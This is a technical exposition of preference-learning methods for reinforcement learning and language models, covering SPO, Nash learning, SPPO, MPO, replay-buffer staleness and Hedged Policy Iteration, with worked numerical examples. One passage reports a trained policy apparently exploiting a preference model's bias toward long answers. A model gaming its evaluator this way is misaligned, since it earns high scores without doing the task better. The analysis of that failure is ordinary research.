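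The first test had three options and three groups of rankers, each of which cared about only one pair of options. Their combined votes formed a cycle. Swamy and colleagues varied the sizes of the groups, which changed the exact minimax winner. They trained each policy for 50 million steps and averaged its choices over the run. SPO's averages almost exactly matched the minimax winner, while the reward-model policy always settled on a single option.

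They also tried to help the baseline. A stronger incentive for random choices kept it from settling too early, but it still ended on one option. Refitting the reward model more often could in theory bring the average closer to the minimax winner, but it made training unstable.

The second test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The preference function compared the endpoints of two trajectories. Each endpoint lost to those in a 45-degree slice ahead of it, and endpoints farther from the centre were better up to a radius of 10. No direction was best, so a minimax winner should use all directions equally and stay well away from the centre. Over the course of training, SPO's robot traced circles with a radius of about 10. Swamy and colleagues could not calculate the exact winner for this task, so the evidence for SPO here is the shape of the robot's path.

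They then tested SPO on simulated control tasks in which the preferred trajectory was the one with the higher true reward. These tasks favour a reward model, because there is a reward function that fits every comparison. SPO still learned at least as quickly as the baseline. It used a million comparisons and the baseline used 2.5 million, though neither method had been tuned to use fewer.

A computer program made all these comparisons. People working at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors would need roughly 800 to 1,400 hours to make a million comparisons, and whole episodes take longer to watch than short clips. With human rankers, SPO would in practice need a *preference model*, a network that learns from a limited set of comparisons to predict which of two trajectories a person would choose. Swamy and colleagues describe this version but did not test it.

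SPO did worse when the labels were noisy. When the experimenters flipped each comparison with a fixed probability, SPO kept up with the reward model on some tasks but was noticeably worse on others. If a trajectory is better than all 100 in the queue and 20% of labels are flipped, its expected reward falls from 1 to 0.6, and chance typically moves it by another 0.08 in either direction. A reward model can smooth out such errors because it fits comparisons from many trajectories together, while SPO uses the labels directly. Smoothing helps when labels are mistaken, but in the three-group test it produced a single favourite even though the groups really disagreed.

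In the last test, the goal was to earn as much reward as possible over an episode while keeping the reward in the final quarter below a cap. A policy that earned reward at a steady rate could collect at most four times the cap. To do better, a policy had to move fast early and slow down at the end, even though it chose its actions from the current state alone. SPO consistently exceeded four times the cap, while the baseline often struggled to do so. The baseline's reward model scored each state-action pair separately, so it could not easily express a rule about one part of the episode.

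### The average policy and the last policy

SPO's guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, but the practical algorithm returns only one of them. This difference hardly matters if one option is clearly best, because the current policy converges to it, but under cyclic preferences the current policy may never converge.

In the gait example, the product of the three probabilities is highest, at 0.037, when each gait has a probability of one third. It starts at 0.0300 and falls to 0.0298 after the update in the table. The three rewards always add up to zero, so the exponential factors multiply to one and only the rescaling changes the product. Unless the three probabilities are already equal, the new probabilities add up to more than one before rescaling, so every update lowers the product and takes the policy farther from the minimax winner. The policy shifts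 towards c, then b, then a, in widening circles.

With suitably small steps, the average over these circles still approaches one third for each gait, but the policy at any given moment can be much easier to beat than that average. If training stops at 80% a, 10% b and 10% c, gait c wins 62% of its comparisons with the final policy. Validation does not solve this, because every unbalanced policy loses to some other policy, and which policy looks best depends on the opponents in the validation set.

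The experiments with cyclic preferences do not settle whether SPO produces a single policy close to the minimax winner. The three-option test reported the average choice over the whole run, and Ant covered all directions by changing direction as training went on. Both results support the theorem about averages.

One solution is to store the policies from training and choose one at random for each episode. This is practical for a small control network, but a language model would require storing many versions of a very large network. Swamy and colleagues also suggest replacing the no-regret algorithm with an "optimistic" one whose last policy converges, though they did not test this.

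### Nash learning from human feedback

Each prompt sets a language model a different task, so it would make no sense to compare its answers with a queue of answers to earlier prompts. For language models, SPO instead samples at least two answers to each prompt and compares them with each other. Swamy and colleagues left experiments with language models to others. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes the field's progress as a move from optimising against a fixed opponent, as IPO does, to self-play.

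*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced such a method at about the same time as SPO. The method trains a preference model for answers to prompts. A policy then learns to win the game defined by that model, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

Unlike a reward model, the preference model can represent cyclic preferences. Its best accuracy on held-out human judgements was about 0.78, compared with 0.76 for a reward model of the same size. This small advantage suggests that a single score captured most of what was predictable in this summarisation data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics behind these methods, reports that one version of the method won 59.8% of comparisons with a model trained by RLHF.

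The penalty gives the game a unique equilibrium and allows the last policy to converge. Nash-MD, one of the algorithms, achieves this convergence by training against a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. But the penalty also changes the equilibrium. In the 60/40 example at β = 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives A 73.1% of the time with the penalty, the same result as IPO, and 100% of the time without the penalty.

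### SPPO

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPPO, which targets the game without the penalty. Wu and colleagues developed it independently of the similarly named SPO. They argue that PPO and soft actor-critic take more effort to run stably on large language models, so they replace reinforcement learning with a simple squared loss.

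In each round, the policy writes several answers to every prompt and a preference model compares them. The ideal update is Hedge again, with an answer's win rate P(y, π_t) against the current policy π_t as the reward. SPPO approximates it by minimising

( log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − η ( P(y, π_t) − ½ ) )²

An answer that wins 50% of the time should keep its probability. With η = 1, an answer that wins 70% of the time has a target of 0.2 and should become 22% more likely, while one that wins 30% of the time should become 18% less likely. The exact update also contains a normalising term, like the log Z in DPO's derivation. SPPO replaces this term with the constant η/2.

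Because each answer has its own target, SPPO's loss directly penalises a fall in the preferred answer's probability, which the DPO loss allows.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each. The policy wrote five answers per prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. They trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test with 805 prompts, GPT-4-Turbo judged the model's answers against GPT-4-Turbo's own. The table gives win rates corrected for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. The starting model scored 17.1%.

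| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Repeated IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |

SPPO also raised the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 38.8%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, Mistral's score rose from 12.6 to 23.3. The gains were less consistent on other tests. Mistral's score on MT-Bench, which uses multi-turn conversations, fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round and reached 7.59 only in the third. Its average on six knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 65.7 to 66.8, then fell to 66.4.

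When PairRM itself judged the final models, IPO's beat SPPO's. Wu and colleagues think IPO had exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers, since its answers averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's 2,163. That is a plausible reason to prefer SPPO's model, but PairRM's preferences defined the game, and no policy should beat a minimax winner under those preferences. SPPO's final model was therefore not a minimax winner, so something else must explain its better results with GPT-4 as judge. Perhaps it followed PairRM's biases less closely.

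The guarantee for SPPO also covers only the average policy. It requires η to shrink as the planned number of rounds grows, but the experiments used three rounds and η = 1,000. At that setting, the usual bound for Hedge is too loose to rule out any outcome. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) has a similar gap between theory and practice. Wu and colleagues point out that its practical version uses the ordinary DPO loss instead of the loss derived from the game.

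### Making the last policy converge

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) address the circling in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO), which adds a penalty for moving away from a *magnet*, a stored copy of an earlier policy. While the magnet is fixed, the game has an equilibrium, and the latest policy's distance from it shrinks by a constant factor at each step. This equilibrium is not a minimax winner, because the magnet pulls the policy towards itself. MPO therefore moves the magnet to the new equilibrium and starts again. Wang and colleagues prove that each new equilibrium is closer to a minimax winner than the one before and that the sequence converges to one.

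In the 60/40 example, suppose the magnet starts at 50% A and the penalty has a strength of 0.1. The first stage ends at 73.1% A, the second at 88.1% and the third at 95.3%, approaching the minimax winner's 100%. The stages also work for the cycle of gaits, because each stage ends at a policy whose rewards come from playing against itself, whereas a Hedge update uses rewards from the policy it is about to leave. As a result, the product of the three probabilities rises at every stage instead of falling as it did in the earlier calculation, so the policy moves inward.

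The proof for the full game does not apply to the version for language models, which saves memory by using the magnet as the opponent too, and replaces both with the current policy after a fixed number of updates. In each stage, the policy therefore learns to beat a frozen opponent. If it reaches the optimum of that stage, the result is exactly a Hedge update with η equal to one over the penalty strength, the same kind of update that circles outward in the gait example.

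The experiments were nevertheless encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to give safer answers, and a separate model scored how harmful its answers were. On one set of prompts, the average harm score fell from 6.37 to −11.38 over three rounds. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play lowered it only to −4.18. GPT-4o rated the final model better than the starting model in 79.5% of cases and worse in 9.6%, with ties in the rest. In a separate comparison, keeping the magnet fixed throughout training gave significantly worse results than updating it.

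Another version of MPO put the penalty into the reward instead of the loss. The two versions are equivalent in theory, yet this one reached only −4.81. Implementation details therefore mattered about as much as self-play did.

On broader tests, Llama-3-8B improved only slightly, from an average of 33.2 to 34.0 over four rounds, but MPO beat PPO and repeated DPO on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that combines real user questions with standard test questions. Wang and colleagues chose safety as their main test because it is a single, well-defined criterion. Such a criterion is unlikely to produce many cycles, so the experiment provides little evidence about how MPO handles rankers who want different things.

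Later work has strengthened the theory more than the evidence from large models. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) lists Iterative Nash Policy Optimization among the methods whose last policy converges, though that method relies on a penalised version of the game. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the penalty in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. They analyse an optimistic form of Hedge, which counts the latest rewards twice and subtracts the previous ones to anticipate the next round. After an initial phase, the distance between its last policy and the equilibrium of the original game shrinks by a constant factor each round.

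The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer some probability. The three gaits meet this condition, but the 60/40 example does not, because its only equilibrium never produces B. The condition will rarely hold for open-ended text, because a language model can produce many answers that everyone would reject, and an equilibrium would generally give them no probability.

Self-play can also miss good answers that the policy rarely produces, because an answer that may never appear in a comparison has no effect on training, whatever its win rate. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that online methods need to look for such answers deliberately. Its algorithm, ENPO, adds an adversarial policy that explores. ENPO avoids the exponential dependence on the strength of the penalty in some earlier regret bounds, and it doesn't require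 training a preference model. *S-SPPO* (2026) builds on SPPO instead, partly because a small preference model can supply all of SPPO's comparisons without new human labels. But the policy then learns to produce answers that the preference model scores highly, which can reflect any biases the model picked up from the people whose choices it was trained to predict.

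## Soft actor-critic and replay buffers when the reward keeps changing

SPO turns comparisons into rewards, then uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train the policy on them. For simulated robots, Swamy and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience and learns from it many times. This reduces the amount of data needed, but in self-play each stored reward is a win rate against the policy at that time, so it becomes wrong as the policy changes.

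### On-policy and off-policy learning

An *on-policy* algorithm, such as PPO, learns only from what the current policy does. PPO collects a batch of experience, makes a few passes over it and then discards it. In the PPO-based experiments of Colaço Carr and colleagues, PPO made ten passes over each batch of 2,048 steps.

An *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from the behaviour of earlier policies. With Swamy and colleagues' SAC settings, the algorithm draws 256 stored steps for every new one it collects, so each step is used in about 256 updates, on average, before newer steps replace it.

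Reusing past experience matters most when new experience is hard to collect. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) and tested a revised version on real robots later that year in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. A small four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours, over roughly 400 episodes. Untrained robots fall often, and too many falls would eventually have damaged this one.

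A robot hand learned to turn a valve in three hours when it received the valve's position directly. An earlier study reported 7.4 hours for PPO on the same task, but the two methods were not tested side by side. Learning from camera images took 20 hours.

SPO compares each new episode with every trajectory in the queue, so an algorithm that learns from fewer episodes also needs fewer comparisons.

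### Soft actor-critic step by step

SAC trains a policy, called the *actor*, alongside a *critic*. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. As in CPL, a temperature α scales a bonus for *entropy*, or randomness in the policy's actions. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take an action from the current policy and store the *transition*: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′.
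2. Draw a random minibatch of stored transitions.
3. For each one, sample a next action a′ from the current policy and compute the target r + γ( Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ).
4. Adjust the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target.
5. Adjust the actor to favour actions with high Q, while keeping some randomness.

Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.2. The critic's estimate for the next action is 5, and the policy takes that action with probability 0.25. The entropy bonus is −0.2 × log 0.25, or 0.28, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5.28 = 5.75. If the critic's estimate for the current action is 5, the update raises it toward 5.75.

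The target is *bootstrapped*, meaning it contains one of the critic's own estimates. This lets the critic learn from a single step without waiting for the episode to end, but errors in its estimates can carry into later ones and grow. SAC therefore trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. It also computes targets from slowly updated copies of the critics.

Old transitions remain useful because the environment has not changed, so only their rewards can go out of date. If a robot leaned too far in some state and fell, that transition still accurately shows what leaning does there, even if the current policy rarely leans. The target also depends on the policy's later choices, but SAC samples new ones in step 3.

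For a given critic, SAC's ideal actor chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). With two actions valued at 1.0 and 0.9, it chooses the better one 73% of the time at α = 0.1 and more than 99.99% of the time at α = 0.01. Swamy and colleagues treat SAC as an approximation to running Hedge in every state, but the resemblance is loose because Hedge uses all past rewards, while SAC's ideal actor depends only on the critic's current estimates. SPO's guarantee for no-regret algorithms therefore doesn't strictly cover SAC.

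The temperature α has to suit the size of the rewards. SPO's per-step rewards are at most 0.001 in a 1,000-step episode, so a temperature that works for rewards near 1 would make its policy almost random. The revised SAC adjusts α automatically until the policy's average entropy reaches a chosen level. For the cyclic Ant task, Swamy and colleagues instead fixed α at 0.0001 because a minimax winner has to stay random.

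### Four stores with similar names

Papers on preference-based training use the word "buffer" for several different stores.

| Store | What goes in | What comes out | What goes wrong with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer | Single transitions with their rewards | Minibatches for the actor and critic | Rewards no longer match current win rates |
| Comparison queue | Recent whole trajectories | Rivals for each new trajectory | Win rates measure success against earlier policies |
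| Preference buffer | Pairs of clips with the ranker's choices | Training data for a reward or preference model | The model must judge behaviour unlike its training data |
| Averaging buffer | Trajectories from all stages of training | Examples for one policy to imitate | Age is harmless, but missing or over-represented stages distort the average |

One trajectory can be in all four. Its steps may stay in the replay buffer for hundreds of episodes, while a queue that holds 100 trajectories drops the whole trajectory after 100 newer ones arrive. A label on one of its clips can stay in the preference buffer indefinitely because it remains a correct record of what the ranker chose.

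SPO's guarantee is for the average policy, so using it would normally require storing every past policy. An averaging buffer can avoid this. HPI, from Colaço Carr and colleagues, saves one trajectory per round, about 490 in all, and can train a single policy to imitate them.

Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, used a replay buffer and a preference buffer together to train a controller for the lights at a simulated four-way junction. The controller's transitions go into the replay buffer. Every 5,000 steps, the system draws 5,120 random pairs of segments from it and keeps the 1,024 pairs on which three reward models disagree most. A language model, GPT-4.1 nano, chooses the better segment in each pair according to written goals, such as cutting emissions without reducing traffic flow much. Its choices go into the preference buffer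 unless it is uncertain.

### How a stored reward becomes wrong

Suppose a trajectory beat 90 of the 100 trajectories in an early queue, so SPO gave it a reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The policy has since improved, and the same trajectory would beat only 30 of the 100 trajectories now in the queue, so its reward should be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A new trajectory that beats 60 of the 100 in the current queue gets a reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

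The replay buffer now contains a reward of 0.8 for the worse trajectory and 0.2 for the better one. Training on these rewards pushes the policy back towards behaviour that would now lose most of its comparisons. Fresh data only partly correct the error, because the critic fits an average of old and new rewards. If the buffer holds one old copy of a behaviour at 0.8 and one new copy at −0.4, the best fit is 0.2. Bootstrapping then spreads the error, because the estimate for one state enters the targets for the states before it.

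The problem affects the whole buffer because a policy's average margin against itself is zero, however skilled it is. Early and late trajectories therefore enter the buffer with roughly the same average reward, even though the later ones are better.

With cyclic preferences, a reward can change sign and then change back. For example, if gait a beats gait b but loses to gait c, its reward is (0.8 − 0.1)/3 = 0.23 when the queue is 80% b and 10% c. If those shares swap, the correct reward is −0.23.

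Reward models cause a milder version of this problem, because each new batch of comparisons changes their scores. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms for this reason, which avoided training on outdated rewards but required far more experience.

### Relabelling old experience

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, combined SAC with a changing reward model by recomputing every reward in the replay buffer whenever the model changed. This is called *relabelling*. PEBBLE works in three stages:

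1. The robot explores without any feedback. It earns a reward for reaching states far from those already in the buffer, which gives the ranker varied behaviour to compare.
2. A ranker compares pairs of clips, and PEBBLE trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on the choices.
3. PEBBLE relabels the whole buffer and continues training with SAC. It then returns to stage 2.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks, using a program that compared pairs of clips and chose the one with the higher true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method built on PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons.

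Lee and colleagues also measured how much each part contributed on the four-legged walking task, over ten runs. Relabelling significantly improved performance, and adding the exploration stage improved it further. Swamy and colleagues also found that fresh labels worked better than stored ones in their reward-model baseline. Both results support relabelling when a reward model supplies the scores, but neither measures how much stale win rates harm SPO.

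The traffic controller also relabels its entire buffer after each reward model update. It learns with deep Q-learning (DQN), another off-policy algorithm, so old rewards would cause the same trouble. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, relabel only the transitions in each minibatch, just before using them. Their 100 simulated annotators make mistakes at different rates, and these inconsistent labels can cause large swings in the reward model. Xue and colleagues also restrict how far the model's internal representation can move from a fixed distribution, which makes the rewards more stable over time.

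Relabelling win rates takes much more work. A reward model can score a single stored transition, but a win rate requires the complete trajectory and a set of rivals. Relabelling 1,000 trajectories against a queue of 100 takes 100,000 comparisons. At the three to five seconds per choice that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed, people would spend roughly 80 to 140 hours on this, and the labels would start to become outdated again with the next episode.

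If the system saves the individual results, it only has to compare each new trajectory with the 1,000 stored ones, without repeating earlier comparisons. That is still ten times the 100 comparisons that SPO makes per episode. A preference model may be able to handle 1,000 comparisons per episode, but that is too many for people. Lee and colleagues, who served as the human trainers in their own experiments, taught robots new behaviours with 50 to 200 comparisons in total and at most an hour of human time. They used 50 comparisons to teach a backflip and 200 to teach waving a front leg.

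Relabelling with a preference model brings back some of the problems of a reward model. The preference model needs its own preference buffer and can be wrong about new behaviour. Its predictions also change when it trains on new labels, so stored win rates can go out of date even if the queue stays the same.

### Shorter buffers

The simplest remedy is to delete old transitions sooner. When Swamy and colleagues used a queue of 100 trajectories, they cut the replay buffer from a million transitions to 100,000 to keep its preference information from becoming too stale. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the smaller buffer holds 100 episodes, and its oldest reward comes from comparisons with trajectories that are about 100 to 200 episodes old.

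The settings with a queue of 10 still used the larger buffer. Under the same assumption, rewards in that buffer could be 1,000 episodes old. The size of the replay buffer therefore affected the age of the rewards far more than the length of the queue did.

With a smaller buffer, SAC uses each transition as often as before, because it still draws 256 old steps for every new one, but those draws come from more recent and less varied experience. This can make the critic's estimates less accurate for situations that the policy no longer visits. PPO avoids old rewards almost entirely, but it discards each batch after a few passes.

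SPO's version for language models compares each new answer only with other new answers to the same prompt, not with old ones, but there are few answers to compare. With two answers, the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1.

SPPO computes its win rates once per round. Its loss compares the policy being trained with the policy that started the round, so these win rates stay valid until the round ends.

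### How long the queue should be

A longer queue gives a less noisy reward but contains older rivals. If the comparisons are independent, the measured win rate of a trajectory with a true win rate of 50% has a standard error of 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of rivals. The reward's standard error is twice as large because the reward runs from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

| Rivals in queue | Standard error of win rate | Standard error of reward | Average age of rivals | Human time per new trajectory |
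|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.32 | about 5 episodes | 30–50 seconds |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | about 50 episodes | 5–8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.03 | about 500 episodes | 50–83 minutes |

The times again assume three to five seconds per choice. A trajectory that should win 60% of its comparisons wins half or fewer about 37% of the time when it is compared with 10 rivals, and about 3% of the time with 100.

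Swamy and colleagues used a queue of 100 rivals for tasks based on a true reward, because they found those preferences noisier. For the cyclic Ant task, their appendix gives a queue length of 10 in one place and 100 in another. They used 1,000 for the test with three options, where each episode was a single choice. The policy could barely change over 1,000 of the 50 million training steps, so even the oldest rivals were nearly current. The safe queue length depends on how much the policy changes while the queue fills, so a lower learning rate makes a longer queue safer.

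If the policy changes quickly, a long queue turns self-play into play against the average of past policies. Suppose a queue of 1,000 contains gait b 700 times and gait c 300 times, but the current policy uses b 30% of the time and c 70%. The reward for gait a is (0.7 − 0.3)/3 = 0.13 when computed from the queue, but it should be (0.3 − 0.7)/3 = −0.13 against the current policy.

Training against the past average can be reasonable. In *fictitious play*, an older method for solving games, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. Colaço Carr and colleagues list it among the standard methods for solving this kind of game. But SPO's guarantee assumes rewards measured against the current policy, so the guarantee does not directly apply when the queue lags behind that policy.

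*Importance weights* can correct the queue in this example. Each old rival's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it entered the queue. Every b gets a weight of 0.3/0.7 and every c gets 0.7/0.3, which changes a's reward from 0.13 to the correct −0.13.

The method fails for long trajectories because the weight is a product of one ratio per step. If the current policy is 1% more likely to take each action in a 1,000-step trajectory, the weight is about 21,000; if it is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A few rivals then determine almost the entire win rate. Applying importance weights to the replay buffer instead would correct how often each old action counts, but it would not update the stored rewards, so a reward of 0.8 that should be −0.4 would stay at 0.8.

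Comparing a policy with its own recent behaviour can also cause problems. Colaço Carr and colleagues first used a queue of 100 recent samples on standard control tasks and found that performance collapsed on easy ones, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The policy soon became nearly perfect and then found it almost impossible to improve on its recent behaviour. Adding 100 samples from the first policy to the comparisons solved the problem.

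In those tasks, the margin was the difference between two true rewards, so weaker rivals raised the reward of every step by the same amount. That probably helped because a pole-balancing episode ends when the pole falls, so when every step has a positive reward, the policy collects more reward by keeping the pole upright longer.

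## Long tasks and comparisons of segments or single steps

SPO splits one reward equally across the steps of a trajectory. In a long task, each step's share carries very little information about the action taken there. Two methods from 2026 use comparisons of smaller pieces of behaviour, single steps in HPI and short segments in SP3O.

### One verdict on a thousand actions

Suppose every step in a trajectory is equally likely to be good or bad, and the ranker prefers the trajectory with more good steps, choosing at random when they tie. Making one step good instead of bad raises a trajectory's chance of being preferred from 41% to 59% in a 10-step task, but only from 49.1% to 50.9% in a 1,000-step task. A learner needs about 130 comparisons in the short task and about 12,600 in the long one before that difference reaches two standard errors.

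Long trajectories are also hard for people to compare. Assmus and colleagues give the example of autonomous driving, where a trajectory can last for hours. Short clips take much less time to compare. Using them, Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier work that used whole trajectories, in less than ten times the human time.

Christiano and colleagues found that people compared short clips nearly as fast as single states, and that the clip comparisons were significantly more helpful. A still frame of a running robot doesn't show whether it is about to fall. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) treats segments as a middle ground between feedback on whole trajectories and feedback on every step, and studies how the division of trajectories into segments affects learning.

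### Markov decision contests

Colaço Carr and colleagues start from comparisons of single steps. In their setting, the *Markov decision contest*, the preference margin M compares one state-action pair, (s, a), with another, (s′, a′). The pairs can come from different moments and different states.

A policy's *occupancy measure* x(s, a) is the share of steps, in the long run, on which the policy is in state s and takes action a. The average margin between two policies depends only on their occupancy measures, x and x′:

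M(π, π′) = sum of x(s, a) × x′(s′, a′) × M((s, a), (s′, a′)) over all pairs of steps

A policy is optimal if this average is at least zero against every other policy. This is the condition for a minimax winner, applied to single steps instead of whole trajectories.

In the gait example, a robot meets the condition by using each gait for a third of its steps. If the table's three columns represent three people, each gets their favourite gait for a third of every episode. But when people split 60/40 between two actions that don't affect what happens next, the optimal policy still always takes the majority's action, so dividing an episode into steps does not protect the minority.

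The average also ignores the order of the steps. In one of Swamy and colleagues' tests, the robot had to keep its reward in the final quarter of an episode below a cap. A margin between single steps can't express that rule unless the state also records the time and the reward so far.

### Why the policy needs no memory

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a policy gains no advantage in a Markov decision contest by basing its actions on everything that has happened in the episode. If a policy with memory has an occupancy measure, some memoryless policy, which looks only at the current state, has the same one. For example, if the policy with memory spends 30% of all steps turning left at a junction and 10% turning right there, the memoryless policy turns left 75% of the time at that junction. The two policies do equally well because the criterion depends only on the occupancy measure. The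 memoryless policy may have to randomise, as it does with the gaits, whereas with a reward function some deterministic policy is always optimal.

The proof requires that a robot following fixed rules ends up moving within the same set of states wherever it starts. An environment with two pits, each impossible to leave, violates this condition. Adding a small probability of restarting at every step restores it.

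The same idea makes the exact problem manageable. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, memoryless policies that never randomise, and the standard way to solve the game gives each one its own variable. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead solve for the occupancy measure, which has only 40 entries. One linear equation per state defines its possible values by requiring the robot to enter each state as often as it occupies it.

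Finding the strongest opponent is then also a linear problem, so the whole game becomes one linear program. For |S| states and |A| actions, the program has |S||A| + |S| + 1 variables and 2|S||A| + |S| + 1 constraints, or 51 and 91 in the example. Solving it takes time polynomial in |S||A|, as it does for an ordinary problem with rewards, even though margins, unlike rewards, can express cyclic preferences. But the program needs a variable for every state-action pair, so it can't be used for a robot whose joints can take any angle.

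### Hedged Policy Iteration

For larger problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose HPI, which repeats three steps and then averages:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its occupancy measure.
2. Score each state-action pair by its average margin over the steps that the policy itself visits. Add up the scores that are likely to follow to obtain a value Q(s, a).
3. In every state, multiply each action's probability by exp(η Q(s, a)) and rescale. This is the Hedge update, applied to each state separately.
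4. After the last round, return a policy whose occupancy measure is the average over all rounds.

Suppose crouching has a score of −0.1, but the jump that follows has a score of 0.3 and later scores average zero. Crouching then has a value of 0.2. With η = 1.5, the setting in the experiments, HPI multiplies the probability of crouching by exp(0.3), or about 1.35, before rescaling.

The fourth step needs averaging because Hedge can keep cycling when preferences are cyclic. HPI averages state-action visits rather than action probabilities, so a policy that visits a state more often has more influence on the average there. If one policy spends 80% of its steps at the junction and always turns left, and another spends 20% there and always turns right, the averaged policy turns left 80% of the time. In the neural-network version, the averaged policy learns by imitating examples from an averaging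 buffer.

After K rounds, no policy has an average margin over the returned policy greater than

4 M_max τ √( log|A| / K )

M_max is the largest possible margin, and τ depends on how long policies take to settle into their long-run pattern of state visits. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. With four actions, τ = 10 and margins between −0.5 and 0.5, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 55,000 rounds. SPO's bound grows with episode length, while HPI's depends on τ instead and so can cover tasks that never end. However, τ may be large when there are many states.

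The guarantee assumes exact visit frequencies and values, and a finite number of states and actions. It therefore doesn't cover the neural-network version, which learned continuous robot movements in fewer than 500 rounds.

### The 13 simulated tasks

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested HPI on 13 tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. An episode lasted 2,048 steps by default, though some ended early. They ran each algorithm ten times per task, for a million steps each time, and measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an algorithm learns quickly and performs well at the end. They also tested HPI-Clip, which replaces the reweighting in step 3 with PPO's clipped update. The main comparison was with a PPO-based version of SPO, which their paper calls SPPO.

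They report that HPI's 95% confidence interval was above SPO's or overlapped with it in 12 of the 13 tasks, so the count includes tasks where the experiment found no clear difference. The table separates the two outcomes for the 11 standard tasks.

| Method | Source of margins | Clearly better than SPO | Intervals overlap | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPI | Exact | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| HPI-Clip | Exact | 7 | 3 | 1 |
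| HPI | Learned | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| HPI-Clip | Learned | 7 | 3 | 1 |

In these 11 tasks, the "preference" with exact margins was the difference between the two steps' true rewards. That gives far more information than a human verdict, which shows only which step is better. The algorithms also compared each new step with up to 200 stored ones, so a single run could use 200 million such differences.

Averaging a step's reward difference over many rivals gives its true reward minus a constant. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that this makes HPI-Clip's objective the same as PPO's. These results therefore mostly show that PPO learns faster from a reward at every step than from one average per episode. In a further test that supports this explanation, the researchers averaged the scores over increasingly long stretches of an episode, which gradually turned HPI-Clip into SPO, and performance fell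 in most environments.

The runs with learned margins are closer to real use. For each task, Colaço Carr and colleagues trained three preference models on 100,000 comparisons drawn from 500 trajectories. But the trajectories came from earlier runs that had used the exact margins, so the training data already included skilled behaviour. People would also need more than 80 hours to make 100,000 comparisons.

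The remaining two tasks had cyclic preferences. In one, a walking robot's high steps beat fast ones, fast steps beat stable ones and stable steps beat high ones, so the best policy spends a third of its time on each. In the other, a robot arm had to trace a circle with its fingertip. HPI and HPI-Clip clearly outperformed SPO on both tasks, with both exact and learned margins.

The researchers trained a PPO opponent against each policy every 200,000 steps to measure how easy the policy was to beat. A weak opponent would make a policy look better than it was, so they also checked the behaviour directly. As training went on, the walker divided its time more evenly and the fingertip drew a larger circle. These results are better evidence for HPI than those from the 11 standard tasks, although both cycles come from fixed rules the researchers wrote rather than from people who disagree.

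### From vote shares to reward differences

SP3O combines two older ideas to work without a reward function. It estimates a reward difference from a vote, then uses that difference directly in a policy gradient.

The first idea appears in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024). Its algorithm, ZPG, changes all of the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction. It runs the old and new policies and asks several rankers to compare each pair of trajectories. ZPG then moves the parameters in that direction if the votes favour the new policy, or in the opposite direction if they favour the old one.

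The size of the move depends on the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share p of votes for one trajectory implies that its reward is higher by

D = ln( p / (1 − p) )

If 8 of 10 rankers prefer the first trajectory, D is ln 4, or about 1.39. Changing one vote shifts D substantially, to 0.85 with 7 votes or 2.20 with 9. A 10–0 vote would make D infinite, so ZPG replaces very high and very low vote shares with fixed limits.

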